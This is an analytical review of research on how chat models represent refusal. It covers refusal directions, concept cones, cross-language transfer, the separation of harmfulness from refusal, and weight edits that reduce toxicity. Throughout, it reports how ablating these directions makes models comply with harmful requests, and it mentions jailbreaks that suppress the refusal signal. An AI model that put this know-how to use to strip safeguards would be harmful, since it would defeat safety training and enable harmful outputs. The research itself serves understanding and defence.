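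They describe a core of features shared by all 11 categories and a tail of features specific to one or a few. Some specialised features responded to requests for threats or harassment, and others to requests for drawings or audio transcription.

The reported size of the core is doubtful. For each of three layers, the paper takes the top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 features for every category and reports that 878 to 893 features appear in all 11 lists. But in its pairwise counts, two categories share only 787 features at one layer, 767 at another and 731 at the third. Any feature in all 11 lists must also be in those two, so the core cannot be larger than these counts. The core could still contain most of each list, though lists of 1,000 probably include many features with little connection to refusal.

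The features are also hard to name. Using all the data, an automated process labelled feature 7137 as responding to requests with missing input, but using only prompts about crime, it labelled the same feature as responding to requests for malware and the exposure of private information.

A simple model shows how a shared core could produce the observed similarities. Let c be a vector for the core, and let s₁ and s₂ be vectors for two specialised parts, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The directions for the two categories are then c + s₁ and c + s₂. Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 1/2, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. Adding either direction adds the same amount of c, which would be enough to cause refusal if later layers respond to c.

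### Ablating one of them often fails

Under this model, averaging over many categories should also isolate the core. With 11 categories, the specialised parts would average to a vector of length 1/√11, or about 0.3, compared with a core of length 1. A direction built from a mixture of refusals should therefore work much better for ablation than one from a single category.

Joad and colleagues report in their main results that ablating most single-category directions turned few refusals into answers, while ablating a "round-robin" direction, computed from prompts drawn from all 11 categories in turn, converted 87.1% of refusals on Qwen, 69.5% on Llama and 81.1% on Gemma. The detailed results in the paper's appendix do not support this description of the three percentages. The table gives the percentage of refusals that each ablation turned into answers.

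| Source of the direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Crimes and torts | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Reported as round-robin in the main results | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| Round-robin, average of five samples | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| One curated set of safety prompts | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| Prompts chosen for clear refusals, average of five samples | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |

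The 87.1% for Qwen matches the result for the curated set, which came from a single safety dataset. The other two figures match the best result from five samples of prompts chosen for clear refusals. Selecting the best sample by its test result also makes a method look better than it is. The actual round-robin direction converted fewer than half of the refusals on every model. On Llama, it did slightly worse than the direction for crimes and torts alone.

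The curated set shows that a single direction can still stop most refusals in these models. The results don't show that mixing categories is the way to find that direction, and the choice of prompts within a category seems to matter at least as much. On Qwen, five round-robin samples built by the same procedure converted between 16.8% and 63.8%.

The safety direction raises a similar problem. Joad and colleagues write that ablating "the safety-derived direction" almost eliminated safety refusals but left 30 to 50% of the refusals for missing abilities or information. They cannot mean the general safety direction in the table, because it converted only 1.8% of refusals on Gemma. Their statement rests on a separate experiment, in which ablation reduced Gemma's refusals to 0 to 6% on four categories of harmful or policy-related prompts, but left 34 to 45% for missing abilities or information.

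They do not say how they built that direction, but they could plausibly have used the curated set. On Gemma, the direction converted 95.7% of safety and policy refusals and 25.0% of the others. The text and the table are consistent if they describe different directions built from similar safety data. It is still puzzling that those directions would differ, because Joad and colleagues also found that random samples from this dataset gave nearly parallel directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

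Some loss of transfer is what we should expect from the geometry. Suppose that a model triggers one kind of refusal by reading along a direction b, and we have found a different direction a, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to b. Adding 2a raises the reading along b by 1, just as adding b would. We can make up for the imperfect match by doubling the strength. Now suppose the activation is b and we ablate a. This leaves b − 0.5a, whose reading along b is

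1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Three quarters of the signal remains, and complete ablation has no strength setting that could be increased to remove more. If the cosine similarity were 0.9, 19% would remain.

So a direction that causes every kind of refusal when added does not necessarily stop every kind when ablated. One direction can be enough to control refusal even if the model represents refusals in several ways, and whether ablation works depends on which refusals were averaged to get the direction. Some refusals could also persist because of backup features that become active only when others are suppressed.

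This geometry cannot explain the results on Gemma. The hate speech direction was similar to the directions for other harmful requests, yet ablating it converted only 0.6% of the refusals in the safety and policy cluster, which includes hate speech. Joad and colleagues take Gemma's results as strong evidence for multiple directions, but the hate speech direction may have been a poor choice for ablation, since it failed even within its own cluster. Joad and colleagues chose one layer and token position per model, whereas Arditi and colleagues selected each direction for its effect when ablated.

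Whether all 11 categories involve refusal is also debatable. The refusal classifier generally agreed with human judgements, but when a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, it counted a reply asking for more details about the friend's tastes as a refusal. If a prompt leaves out necessary information, asking for it is the helpful response. We might not want ablation to remove that behaviour, and its survival after ablation is weak evidence that safety refusal has a second direction.

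### Refusal on instruction

Wang and colleagues give their steering dimensionality an exact definition. Let S(k) be the share of responses in which an intervention on k dimensions had the intended effect and the text remained coherent. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if

S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

Both conditions, improvement up to t and saturation after it, must hold for adding the directions as well as for ablating them.

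They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, building each from 200 contrasting pairs. One dimension was enough to suppress safety refusals, even when the prompt explicitly told the model to decline harmful requests.

Several distinct directions worked, which is consistent with the independent directions and cones that optimisation studies have found. Principal component analysis, one way of constructing such directions, did not give effective control on Llama. It subtracts the average difference between the pairs before finding the main directions of variation. For safety refusals, that average is the usual refusal direction, so the method may have discarded the most useful vector.

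When the models were told to refuse everything, ablating the safety subspace did little to stop refusals, even of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also built subspaces specifically for this general refusal. Ablating these did not work in any of the four test settings on Llama, while on Qwen it changed the refusals but seriously damaged the text.

These failures need not mean that general refusal is high-dimensional. To build the general subspace, they compared a harmless question followed by a refusal with the same question followed by an answer, and read the activations at the end. Those activations reflect a response that is already written, and may differ from the ones that make a model start refusing. They also ablated only in the middle third of the layers, while Arditi and colleagues ablated at all of them. Finally, a model told to refuse everything is following an instruction,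 which may involve few of the mechanisms that safety training creates.

The samples were also small, with 50 prompts per test setting and three responses to each prompt. For a success rate of 90%, 50 independent prompts give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is enough to show that one direction has a large effect, but not to rule out a gain of a few points from a second direction. Incoherent answers also count as failures, so the ablation scores for three and five dimensions on Qwen cannot show whether further control was possible.

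### Harmfulness and refusal

Gemma's refusal on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous is consistent with the suspicion that the usual refusal direction carries information about harm. The two sets of prompts used to compute that direction differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template markers that follow the instruction.

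At the last token of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, and harmful requests that the model answered were closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse, and those same requests were closer to harmless ones that the model answered. A difference in means therefore gives a harmfulness direction at the earlier token and a refusal direction at the later one.

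Adding either direction can make a model refuse, but Zhao and colleagues report that the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. The similarity could be low partly because the directions come from different tokens.

To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, they also asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally replies "No" for a harmless request such as making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

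That result alone is ambiguous because "No" is both the correct answer and a common way to refuse. In a discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, one reader objected that a model replying "No" has answered the question, not refused it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the term "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that the direction may simply produce words associated with refusal.

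The test with harmful requests is more informative. When asked whether a request to make a bomb could cause harm, the model normally replied "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the reply to "No". If that direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly". It seems instead to have pushed the model towards negative words.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) could suppress the refusal signal while the model's activations still indicated that the request was harmful. They used this to build a detector from those activations. On prompts that used persuasion to get harmful answers from Qwen2, the detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

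Not every result fits a clean separation by token. Joad and colleagues compared Gemma's activations near the end of refused benign prompts with those near the end of answered benign prompts. If these activations mainly reflected refusal, the difference should have pointed in nearly the same direction as the standard difference between refused harmful and answered benign prompts. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.10, so the standard direction in Gemma may still encode a good deal about harmfulness. However, some of these comparisons included few refused benign prompts, and Gemma may differ from the models that Zhao and colleagues studied.

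Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of risk than refusal directions do. Similarly, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, which studied Olmo 3 7B over the course of its training, found that directions for different kinds of harm share a structured space but do not merge into a single direction. Joad and colleagues also found that refusal directions are consistent, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.92 among four categories of requests that models refuse on safety or policy grounds. This consistency does not extend to refusals for missing abilities or information.

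### Transfer between languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that a refusal direction from English prompts transfers widely to other languages, although it might be expected to work only in English if refusal directions depend on the prompts used to compute them. They translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages and tested several open models on 572 harmful prompts per language.

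Ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance in every language where the models normally refused. Ablating the German, Chinese or Thai direction instead raised compliance to close to or above 90% in most languages. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

A model can use the same refusal direction across languages and still refuse less often in some of them. Before any edit, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. Their measurements do not fully support this explanation, because separation on Llama was higher for Yoruba than for German, where the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests.

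The transfer also occurs in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over several passes, rather than from left to right. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that steering against refusal transferred from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English in these models.

Yoruba was the only language in the 14-language study where the models mostly failed to refuse, so the study left unclear whether a direction from such a language would work in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested this with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B. Before any edit, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

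Ablating the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93.2%, while ablating the Tajik direction raised it to only 33.2%. Ablating the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English, where compliance was 5.9%, and reduced compliance in Bashkir itself to 72.2%.

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably control refusal in any of the languages tested. The Tajik direction is a partial exception, because it raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, removing about 63% of the refusals. These results come from one model and machine-translated prompts, and Ivanova had the least confidence in the Bashkir translations.

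The English direction, by contrast, worked even in the languages where the model rarely refused. Ablating it removed about 80% of the model's refusals in Bashkir and about 90% in Tajik. Adding it reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in these languages, and does so largely through the direction that controls refusal in English.

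The Bashkir prompts do not reveal that direction, probably because the model answers most of the harmful ones. Their average then contains little refusal, and subtracting the harmless average leaves mainly other differences between the two sets. The choice of layer may also contribute. The Bashkir and English directions were almost at right angles at the layer where Ivanova compared the languages, but they were most similar several layers later.

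## Refusal experiments with directions found by optimisation

A direction found by averaging depends heavily on the prompts used, as the Bashkir direction showed. With optimisation, researchers instead specify what a refusal direction should do when they add or ablate it, and a computer searches for a direction that does this.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They found many, and concluded that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. The directions do control refusal, but the conclusion about independent mechanisms is much less certain.

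### Searching for a direction by its effects

Wollschläger and colleagues require a refusal direction to have two properties. The first, monotonic scaling, means that the probability of refusal rises as one adds more of the direction to the activations. The second, surgical ablation, means that ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless prompts.

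The search starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent, repeatedly making the small change that reduces a penalty fastest. The penalty is higher if ablating the direction fails to stop refusals of harmful prompts, if adding it fails to make the model refuse harmless ones, or if ablating it changes the model's token probabilities on harmless prompts. Developers also train models by gradient descent, but here the model's weights stay fixed and only the direction changes.

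A difference in means depends only on the activations at one point in the model. The optimisation also accounts for how later layers use those activations, and it penalises side effects directly. This can matter in practice because few difference-in-means directions may be usable. In Qwen2.5 7B, only one of those taken from different layers and token positions both caused refusal reliably and had acceptably small side effects.

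Ablating the optimised directions was no better at stopping refusal than ablating the averaged ones. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, compliance rates under the two methods differed by at most 2.3 percentage points in any model. The optimised directions had smaller side effects. On TruthfulQA, the test where Arditi and colleagues had found the clearest damage, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 before any edit, 52.8 after ablation of the averaged direction and 56.7 after ablation of the optimised one. Across the seven models, the drop in score was on average 40% smaller with the optimised direction, ranging from 10% smaller in Qwen2.5 3B to 61% smaller in Qwen2.5 14B.

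Much of the damage on TruthfulQA came from the choice of direction rather than from removing refusal. Every model still lost 1.8 to 4.4 points, which fits the suggestion by Arditi and colleagues that the test's topics are close to those that models refuse to discuss.

Wollschläger and colleagues also added the optimised direction to Gemma 2 2B at various strengths to increase refusal. It gave an equal or better trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

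### Concept cones

To find out whether other directions have the same two properties, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole sets of them. Take k vectors b₁, …, bₖ, each of length one and all at right angles to each other. The concept cone consists of every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one λᵢ > 0

The cone's dimension, k, is the number of its basis vectors. For example, if b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. Every direction in the cone has to control refusal, not only the basis vectors.

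The whole plane would not work because it includes −b₁, and adding −b₁ should make refusal less likely. It also includes directions that have no effect when ablated. Suppose harmful prompts are at (1, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Ablating b₁ removes one of the two coordinates, and ablating the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 removes both. Ablating (1, −1)/√2 removes nothing, because (1, 1) has no component along it.

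To test the cones, they drew 256 random directions from each one and ablated them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, but the weakest directions were much less effective in higher-dimensional cones. The decline was faster in the smaller Qwen2.5 models than in the larger ones, and in Gemma 2 2B it became severe at five dimensions. The directions were more reliable at causing refusal than at removing it. When added to Qwen2.5 models, most of them still caused refusal, even those from the higher-dimensional cones.

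Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models support larger cones because their residual streams have more dimensions, which leaves room for more separate directions. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in Qwen2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version.

A cone could also form around a single refusal direction. The direction in the middle of a k-dimensional cone has a cosine similarity of 1/√k with each basis vector. If that direction carried the whole refusal signal, ablating one basis vector would remove 1/k of that signal, or half in two dimensions and a fifth in five. Ablating a basis vector would still stop refusal if this partial reduction were enough, and ablation would become less effective as the dimension grew, as the experiments found.

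In a further test on Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled a few directions for each prompt from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one. This produced more compliance than ablating a single optimised direction and keeping the best of the same number of sampled responses. The directions therefore seem to have distinct effects that complement each other to some extent. With more samples, random variation between responses mattered more than the choice of direction.

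Cones also occur outside refusal. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, applied the method to simple factual statements that a model had to judge with "Yes" or "No". They measured how often ablating a direction changed a correct "Yes" to "No". With five-dimensional cones, this rate was 97.3 to 100% in the three largest models, but only 65.3% in Qwen2.5 3B and 27.1% in Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen2.5 3B, the rate was lower with a two-dimensional cone (45.1%) than with a four-dimensional one (78.9%), so the search probably doesn't always find the best cone available.

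Yu and colleagues interpret their cones as representing truth, but a direction for answering "Yes" would also satisfy their objective. Either way, finding five-dimensional cones for such a simple judgement suggests that this kind of search may commonly produce such cones.

The search also requires the directions to be at right angles to each other, so the right angles are not a discovery about the model. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) objects that this requirement favours geometric separation over the continuity of the refusal concept. Its own method, which doesn't require right angles, found several refusal directions that were strongly aligned with each other.

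### Representational independence

Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Suppose a layer reads the residual stream along r and writes along v only when there is a signal along r. Ablating r does not change the component along v at that point, since r·v = 0, but the layer now has no signal to read, so it writes nothing along v.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence in real models. They searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the averaged one, then measured how strongly the activations on 128 harmful prompts pointed along each direction at each layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

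They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let x be the activation at some layer in an ordinary run, and let x₍ₐ₎ and x₍b₎ be the activations at the same layer when a researcher ablates direction a or direction b throughout the run. The directions are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, a) = cos(x₍b₎, a) and cos(x, b) = cos(x₍ₐ₎, b)

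Under this condition, ablating one direction does not change how strongly the activation points along the other. The search can only approximate the condition, by penalising any change.

Optimisation produced several refusal directions in each model that were approximately independent of the averaged direction and of each other. All of them stopped refusal more often than random vectors did, but those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, even the first gave a compliance rate of roughly 36%, compared with 78.6% for the averaged direction.

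Ablating the independent directions together worked better. In Gemma 2 2B, compliance rose with each direction added. With four directions, it exceeded the compliance from ablating the averaged direction, and adding more brought little further gain. Combining averaged directions from different layers did not help. Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

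The combined averages failed, which shows that ablating more vectors is not enough by itself. But averages from different layers may be nearly identical, in which case ablating the second would remove little more. The averaged direction is also a weak baseline, because a single optimised direction had already done slightly better in the same model (79.9%). *WRDO* (Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating a cone did better than ablating one optimised direction in one model, by 3.3 points, and worse in two others, by 5.5 and 8.5 points.

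Representational independence also doesn't imply separate mechanisms. In Jiang's example, a model stores the same value along two directions, which would be representationally independent apart from a small effect on the activation's total length. Similarly, if a model computes once whether a prompt is harmful and writes the result along four directions, ablating more of them would remove more of the signal and raise compliance, as in Gemma 2 2B.

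### Several directions in newer Qwen models

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, used a cheaper search, the recursive feature machine. It trains a nonlinear classifier to distinguish the activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. For each activation, it then computes the gradient g, which points in the direction that changes the classifier's output fastest, and averages the products of these gradients:

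M = average of ggᵀ

The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive. The method retrains the classifier with more weight on those directions, and repeats. A nonlinear classifier can yield several directions, ranked by importance, whereas a linear one would yield only one because its gradient is the same everywhere.

This search optimises only the classifier, so ablation separately tests whether the directions affect refusal. Winninger built the directions from prompts in four languages, paired by similar topics, such as hacking into a government database and securing one. The weight edit removed the first direction fully and the later ones partly. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model then answered.

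| Model | Unedited | Averaged direction | RFM, 1 direction | RFM, 3 | RFM, 5 | Cone, 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 | 72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 | 79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 | 56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 | 34 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 | not tested |

The result for Qwen3 8B is the best evidence here that one direction can be too few. Compliance rose from 20% with one direction to 73% with five. The two AI judges that scored the answers agreed only 84% of the time, but their disagreement is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

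Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Wollschläger and colleagues reached 76.2% compliance in Qwen2.5 14B by ablating one averaged direction. Qwen3 models were trained differently, and they reason at length before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to refuse. Winninger also chose layers by the classifier's accuracy and calls this selection "extremely basic", so a better single direction may exist. In Qwen3 14B, even ablating five directions left most refusals in place.

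Using more directions from the cone made less difference. Going from one direction to five raised compliance by 3 to 5 points in the three smaller models and by 11 in Qwen3 8B. Winninger fitted the cones to different prompts, with the models' reasoning switched off, so the table does not compare the two methods fairly.

The later directions from the recursive feature machine do not behave like refusal directions in Wollschläger and colleagues' sense. Ablating them without the first direction had much less effect. When Winninger added them to Qwen3 8B on harmless prompts, the second caused some refusals but soon made the text nonsensical, and the third, fourth and fifth caused almost none. These later directions may carry part of the refusal signal that the first misses, which would make them useful for ablation but poor at causing refusal.

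### Directions the model does not normally use

A search for any direction that changes the output may find one that plays no part in ordinary refusals. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* using patching, which copies the component along a direction from one run of a model into another.

Their argument extends to ablation. Suppose that the first coordinate is 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second coordinate, but it is 0 for every ordinary prompt. Harmful prompts are then at (2, 0) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Ablating d = (1, 1)/√2 moves the harmful prompts to

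(2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1)

The second coordinate is now negative. If a negative value inhibits refusal, the ablation will stop refusals and leave harmless prompts unchanged. If a positive value causes refusal, adding d will make the model refuse. When both conditions hold, d has both refusal properties, even though the model's ordinary refusals depend on neither coordinate.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a model that had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence. Gradient descent produced a direction that appeared to encode the names' positions, but the layer containing it contributed almost nothing to the task.

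This objection is weaker for refusal. The example depends on a coordinate that differs between prompts but does not affect any later layer. Such coordinates are common among a layer's internal activations, because the layer's output matrix maps many directions to zero. Makelov and colleagues argue that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream, where the refusal experiments intervene. Wollschläger and colleagues also confirmed their results for single optimised directions on two other sets of harmful requests, so the results were not just due to peculiarities of the training prompts. Neither point proves that the model normally uses every direction in a cone.

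### Different directions with the same mechanism

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how refusal vectors act on the rest of a model. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they compared an averaged vector with two they trained by different methods. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

For each vector, Cheng and colleagues identified a small set of connections between the model's parts that carried at least 85% of the vector's effect. The sets overlapped by about 90%, and the connections found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Random sets of connections twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect. Vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore work through largely the same mechanism. They added or subtracted the vectors at one layer and did not test ablation, so their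 result does not directly contradict the findings on independent directions.

A single signal can even produce a perfect cone. Suppose that a model writes refusal along u = (1, 1, 1) and reads it along w = (1, 1, −1), so the reading is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Ablating the first coordinate changes the activation to (0, 1, 1) and the reading to 0, as does ablating the second coordinate, which gives (1, 0, 1). Ablating any direction in the cone between these two coordinate axes reduces the reading to zero or below, and adding any of them raises it. This two-dimensional cone meets both requirements, even though the model has one refusal variable and one way of reading it. The number of effective directions, like the number of erased directions, therefore need not equal the number of underlying variables.

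The training targets are another reason for caution, because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same example responses, which they had produced by ablating or adding the averaged direction. The shared targets therefore partly explain why the directions behave similarly. The researchers acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and suggest using more varied targets. Their best evidence that the directions have distinct effects is the gain from ablating several together, but copies of one signal could also produce that gain.

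### General damage and random directions

Ablating more directions might also reduce refusal by damaging the model. Winninger tested this by ablating random directions. In Qwen3 8B and 14B, ablating up to ten of them did not change the refusal rate. In the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, random ablation raised compliance from 22% to 45%. Ablating five learned directions in that model produced 94% compliance, but part of that may therefore be due to damage rather than the removal of refusal directions.

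In a similar control for steering, *Angular Steering* (2025) rotated activations within a plane defined by two random directions. This had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models.

Random directions are a rather lenient control, because ablating five of them in a 2,000-dimensional space removes on average only 0.25% of an activation's squared length. Ablating learned directions may remove much more, including information the model needs for other tasks. A stricter control would ablate directions that are unrelated to refusal but remove as much of the activation as the learned ones do.

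Tests of other abilities help to fill this gap. Wollschläger and colleagues penalised side effects during the search, and their benchmark scores show that this worked for single directions. They give no such scores for ablating four or more directions together. Those scores are needed because ablating several directions can make a model's answers incoherent, as Wang and colleagues found.

Winninger tested the edited models on MMLU, a benchmark of knowledge in many subjects. Qwen3 8B kept its score after several ablations, so general damage probably does not explain its rise in compliance. Qwen3 14B's score fell even though the model still refused most harmful requests, and Winninger could not explain the drop.

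## Studies of weights: toxicity edits and safety training

In the refusal experiments, researchers searched for directions in the activations that prompts produce. Others have looked for harmful behaviour in the weights, either by measuring how safety training changes them or by deleting directions from them. Most of this work concerns toxic text, meaning the insults, slurs and obscenities that models learn from web data.

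### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 355 million parameters. They concentrated on its MLPs, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. An MLP's output is a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + … + mₙvₙ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

Each term belongs to one neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream x with its key vector kᵢ. The function σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into small negative numbers. The result mᵢ sets how much of the value vector vᵢ the neuron adds to the stream. The vectors kᵢ and vᵢ are model weights, and GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 such pairs in each of its 24 layers.

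Lee and colleagues looked for toxic value vectors by training a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or not, then picking the 128 vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these raise the probability of swear words, insults or sexual terms. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations.

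They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text in a pair relative to the other. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before DPO.

Many small changes can have a large effect if they point the same way. Suppose training moves each of one layer's 4,096 value vectors, all of length one, by 0.01 along −u, where u is a direction at right angles to them. Each vector keeps a cosine similarity of 0.99995 with its old version. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, with an activation of, say, −0.05. Such a neuron now adds

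−0.05 × (−0.01u) = 0.0005u

to the stream. All 4,096 together add about 2u. If the shifts had pointed in random directions, the total would have been about 64 times smaller. Now suppose a toxic neuron in a later layer reads the stream along −u, and its reading was 1.5. It falls to about −0.5, and the neuron writes almost nothing.

Lee and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2. The value vectors in earlier layers had mostly moved in the direction opposite to the overall shift in the residual stream, but their activations were small and negative, so their contributions pointed in the same direction as the shift. They concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic vectors rather than removing them. When they made a few toxic neurons easier to trigger, the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

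### Toxicity outside the toxic neurons

The bypass explains only part of the drop in toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In each model before DPO, they took the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe and set their activations to their post-DPO averages. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in Llama and Gemma.

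The rest came from small changes across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, 52 to 58% of neurons wrote less along the probe's direction, and the others wrote more. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that wrote less into four groups, according to whether the value vector pointed towards or away from the probe and whether the neuron's activation had been positive or negative. Applying the changes in all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. This could outdo DPO because it left out the neurons that wrote more along the probe's direction.

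Yang and colleagues also report that activations fell in the toxic-aligned groups and rose in the others. This isn't really a separate finding, because a neuron whose value vector barely changes and points towards the probe can write less along the probe only if its activation falls. Across all neurons, the change in activation had almost no correlation with alignment to the probe (0.001 to 0.004), and they describe the changes as largely random.

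A neuron with a negative activation outputs its value vector with the sign reversed, so even an "anti-toxic" vector can produce toxic words. Consistent with this, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Projecting Out the Malice* that silencing the 500 most toxic value vectors reduced the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B.

Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the single probe with three directions extracted from 128 toxic value vectors in GPT-2. The directions corresponded roughly to curses, mild insults and sexual terms. About 74.7% of the model's value vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from at least one other, so the same vector could count as toxic along one direction and anti-toxic along another. Yang and colleagues therefore gave up on sorting neurons by subspace.

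We would expect about this percentage if most value vectors had nothing to do with toxicity. A vector with no connection to toxicity is equally likely to point towards or away from each direction, so with three independent directions it has a 1 − 2/8, or 75%, chance of mixed signs. The result still shows that whether a neuron is labelled toxic or anti-toxic depends on the axis chosen, which is also a problem for the four groups.

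### ProFS

If toxicity is not located in particular neurons, one can try to delete the directions along which any neuron writes it. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called ProFS (projection filter for subspaces).

ProFS starts from pairs of texts, one toxic and one not. Uppaal and colleagues used 500 pairs, in which a model had continued the same Wikipedia sentence in two ways. At each layer, they recorded an embedding (an activation that represents the whole text) for each member of a pair. They stacked the toxic embeddings as the rows of a matrix X⁺ and the others as the rows of X⁻, and subtracted:

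T₀ = X⁺ − X⁻

If both texts share a subject, the subtraction cancels most of it. What remains also includes a component along μ, the average non-toxic embedding, which corresponds to commas, "the" and other frequent tokens. ProFS removes this component from every row:

T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²)

Singular value decomposition then finds the directions along which the rows of T are largest, in descending order, and the first k define the toxic subspace. The last step applies the weight ablation described earlier, W′ = (I − P)W, only to the matrices that hold the value vectors in the upper layers, so attention and the lower layers can still write along the deleted directions.

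The decomposition can yield several directions because it uses each pair separately. Its result also doesn't depend on which text in a pair is labelled toxic. Take two pairs with differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and the largest singular direction is (1, 0). If someone mislabels the second pair, its difference becomes (−2, 1) and the average becomes (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the correct average, but the largest singular direction is still (1, 0). When Uppaal and colleagues swapped half the labels, ProFS was almost as effective as with correct labels, while DPO raised toxicity above the original level.

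This robustness means that ProFS finds whatever differs most between the paired texts, whether or not that difference is toxicity. In one layer of GPT-2, the first two directions corresponded to obscenities and insults, the third to disclaimers and the fourth to nations and political ideas. Some of the toxic continuations had moved to a different subject from their partners, so subtraction did not cancel out the subject matter.

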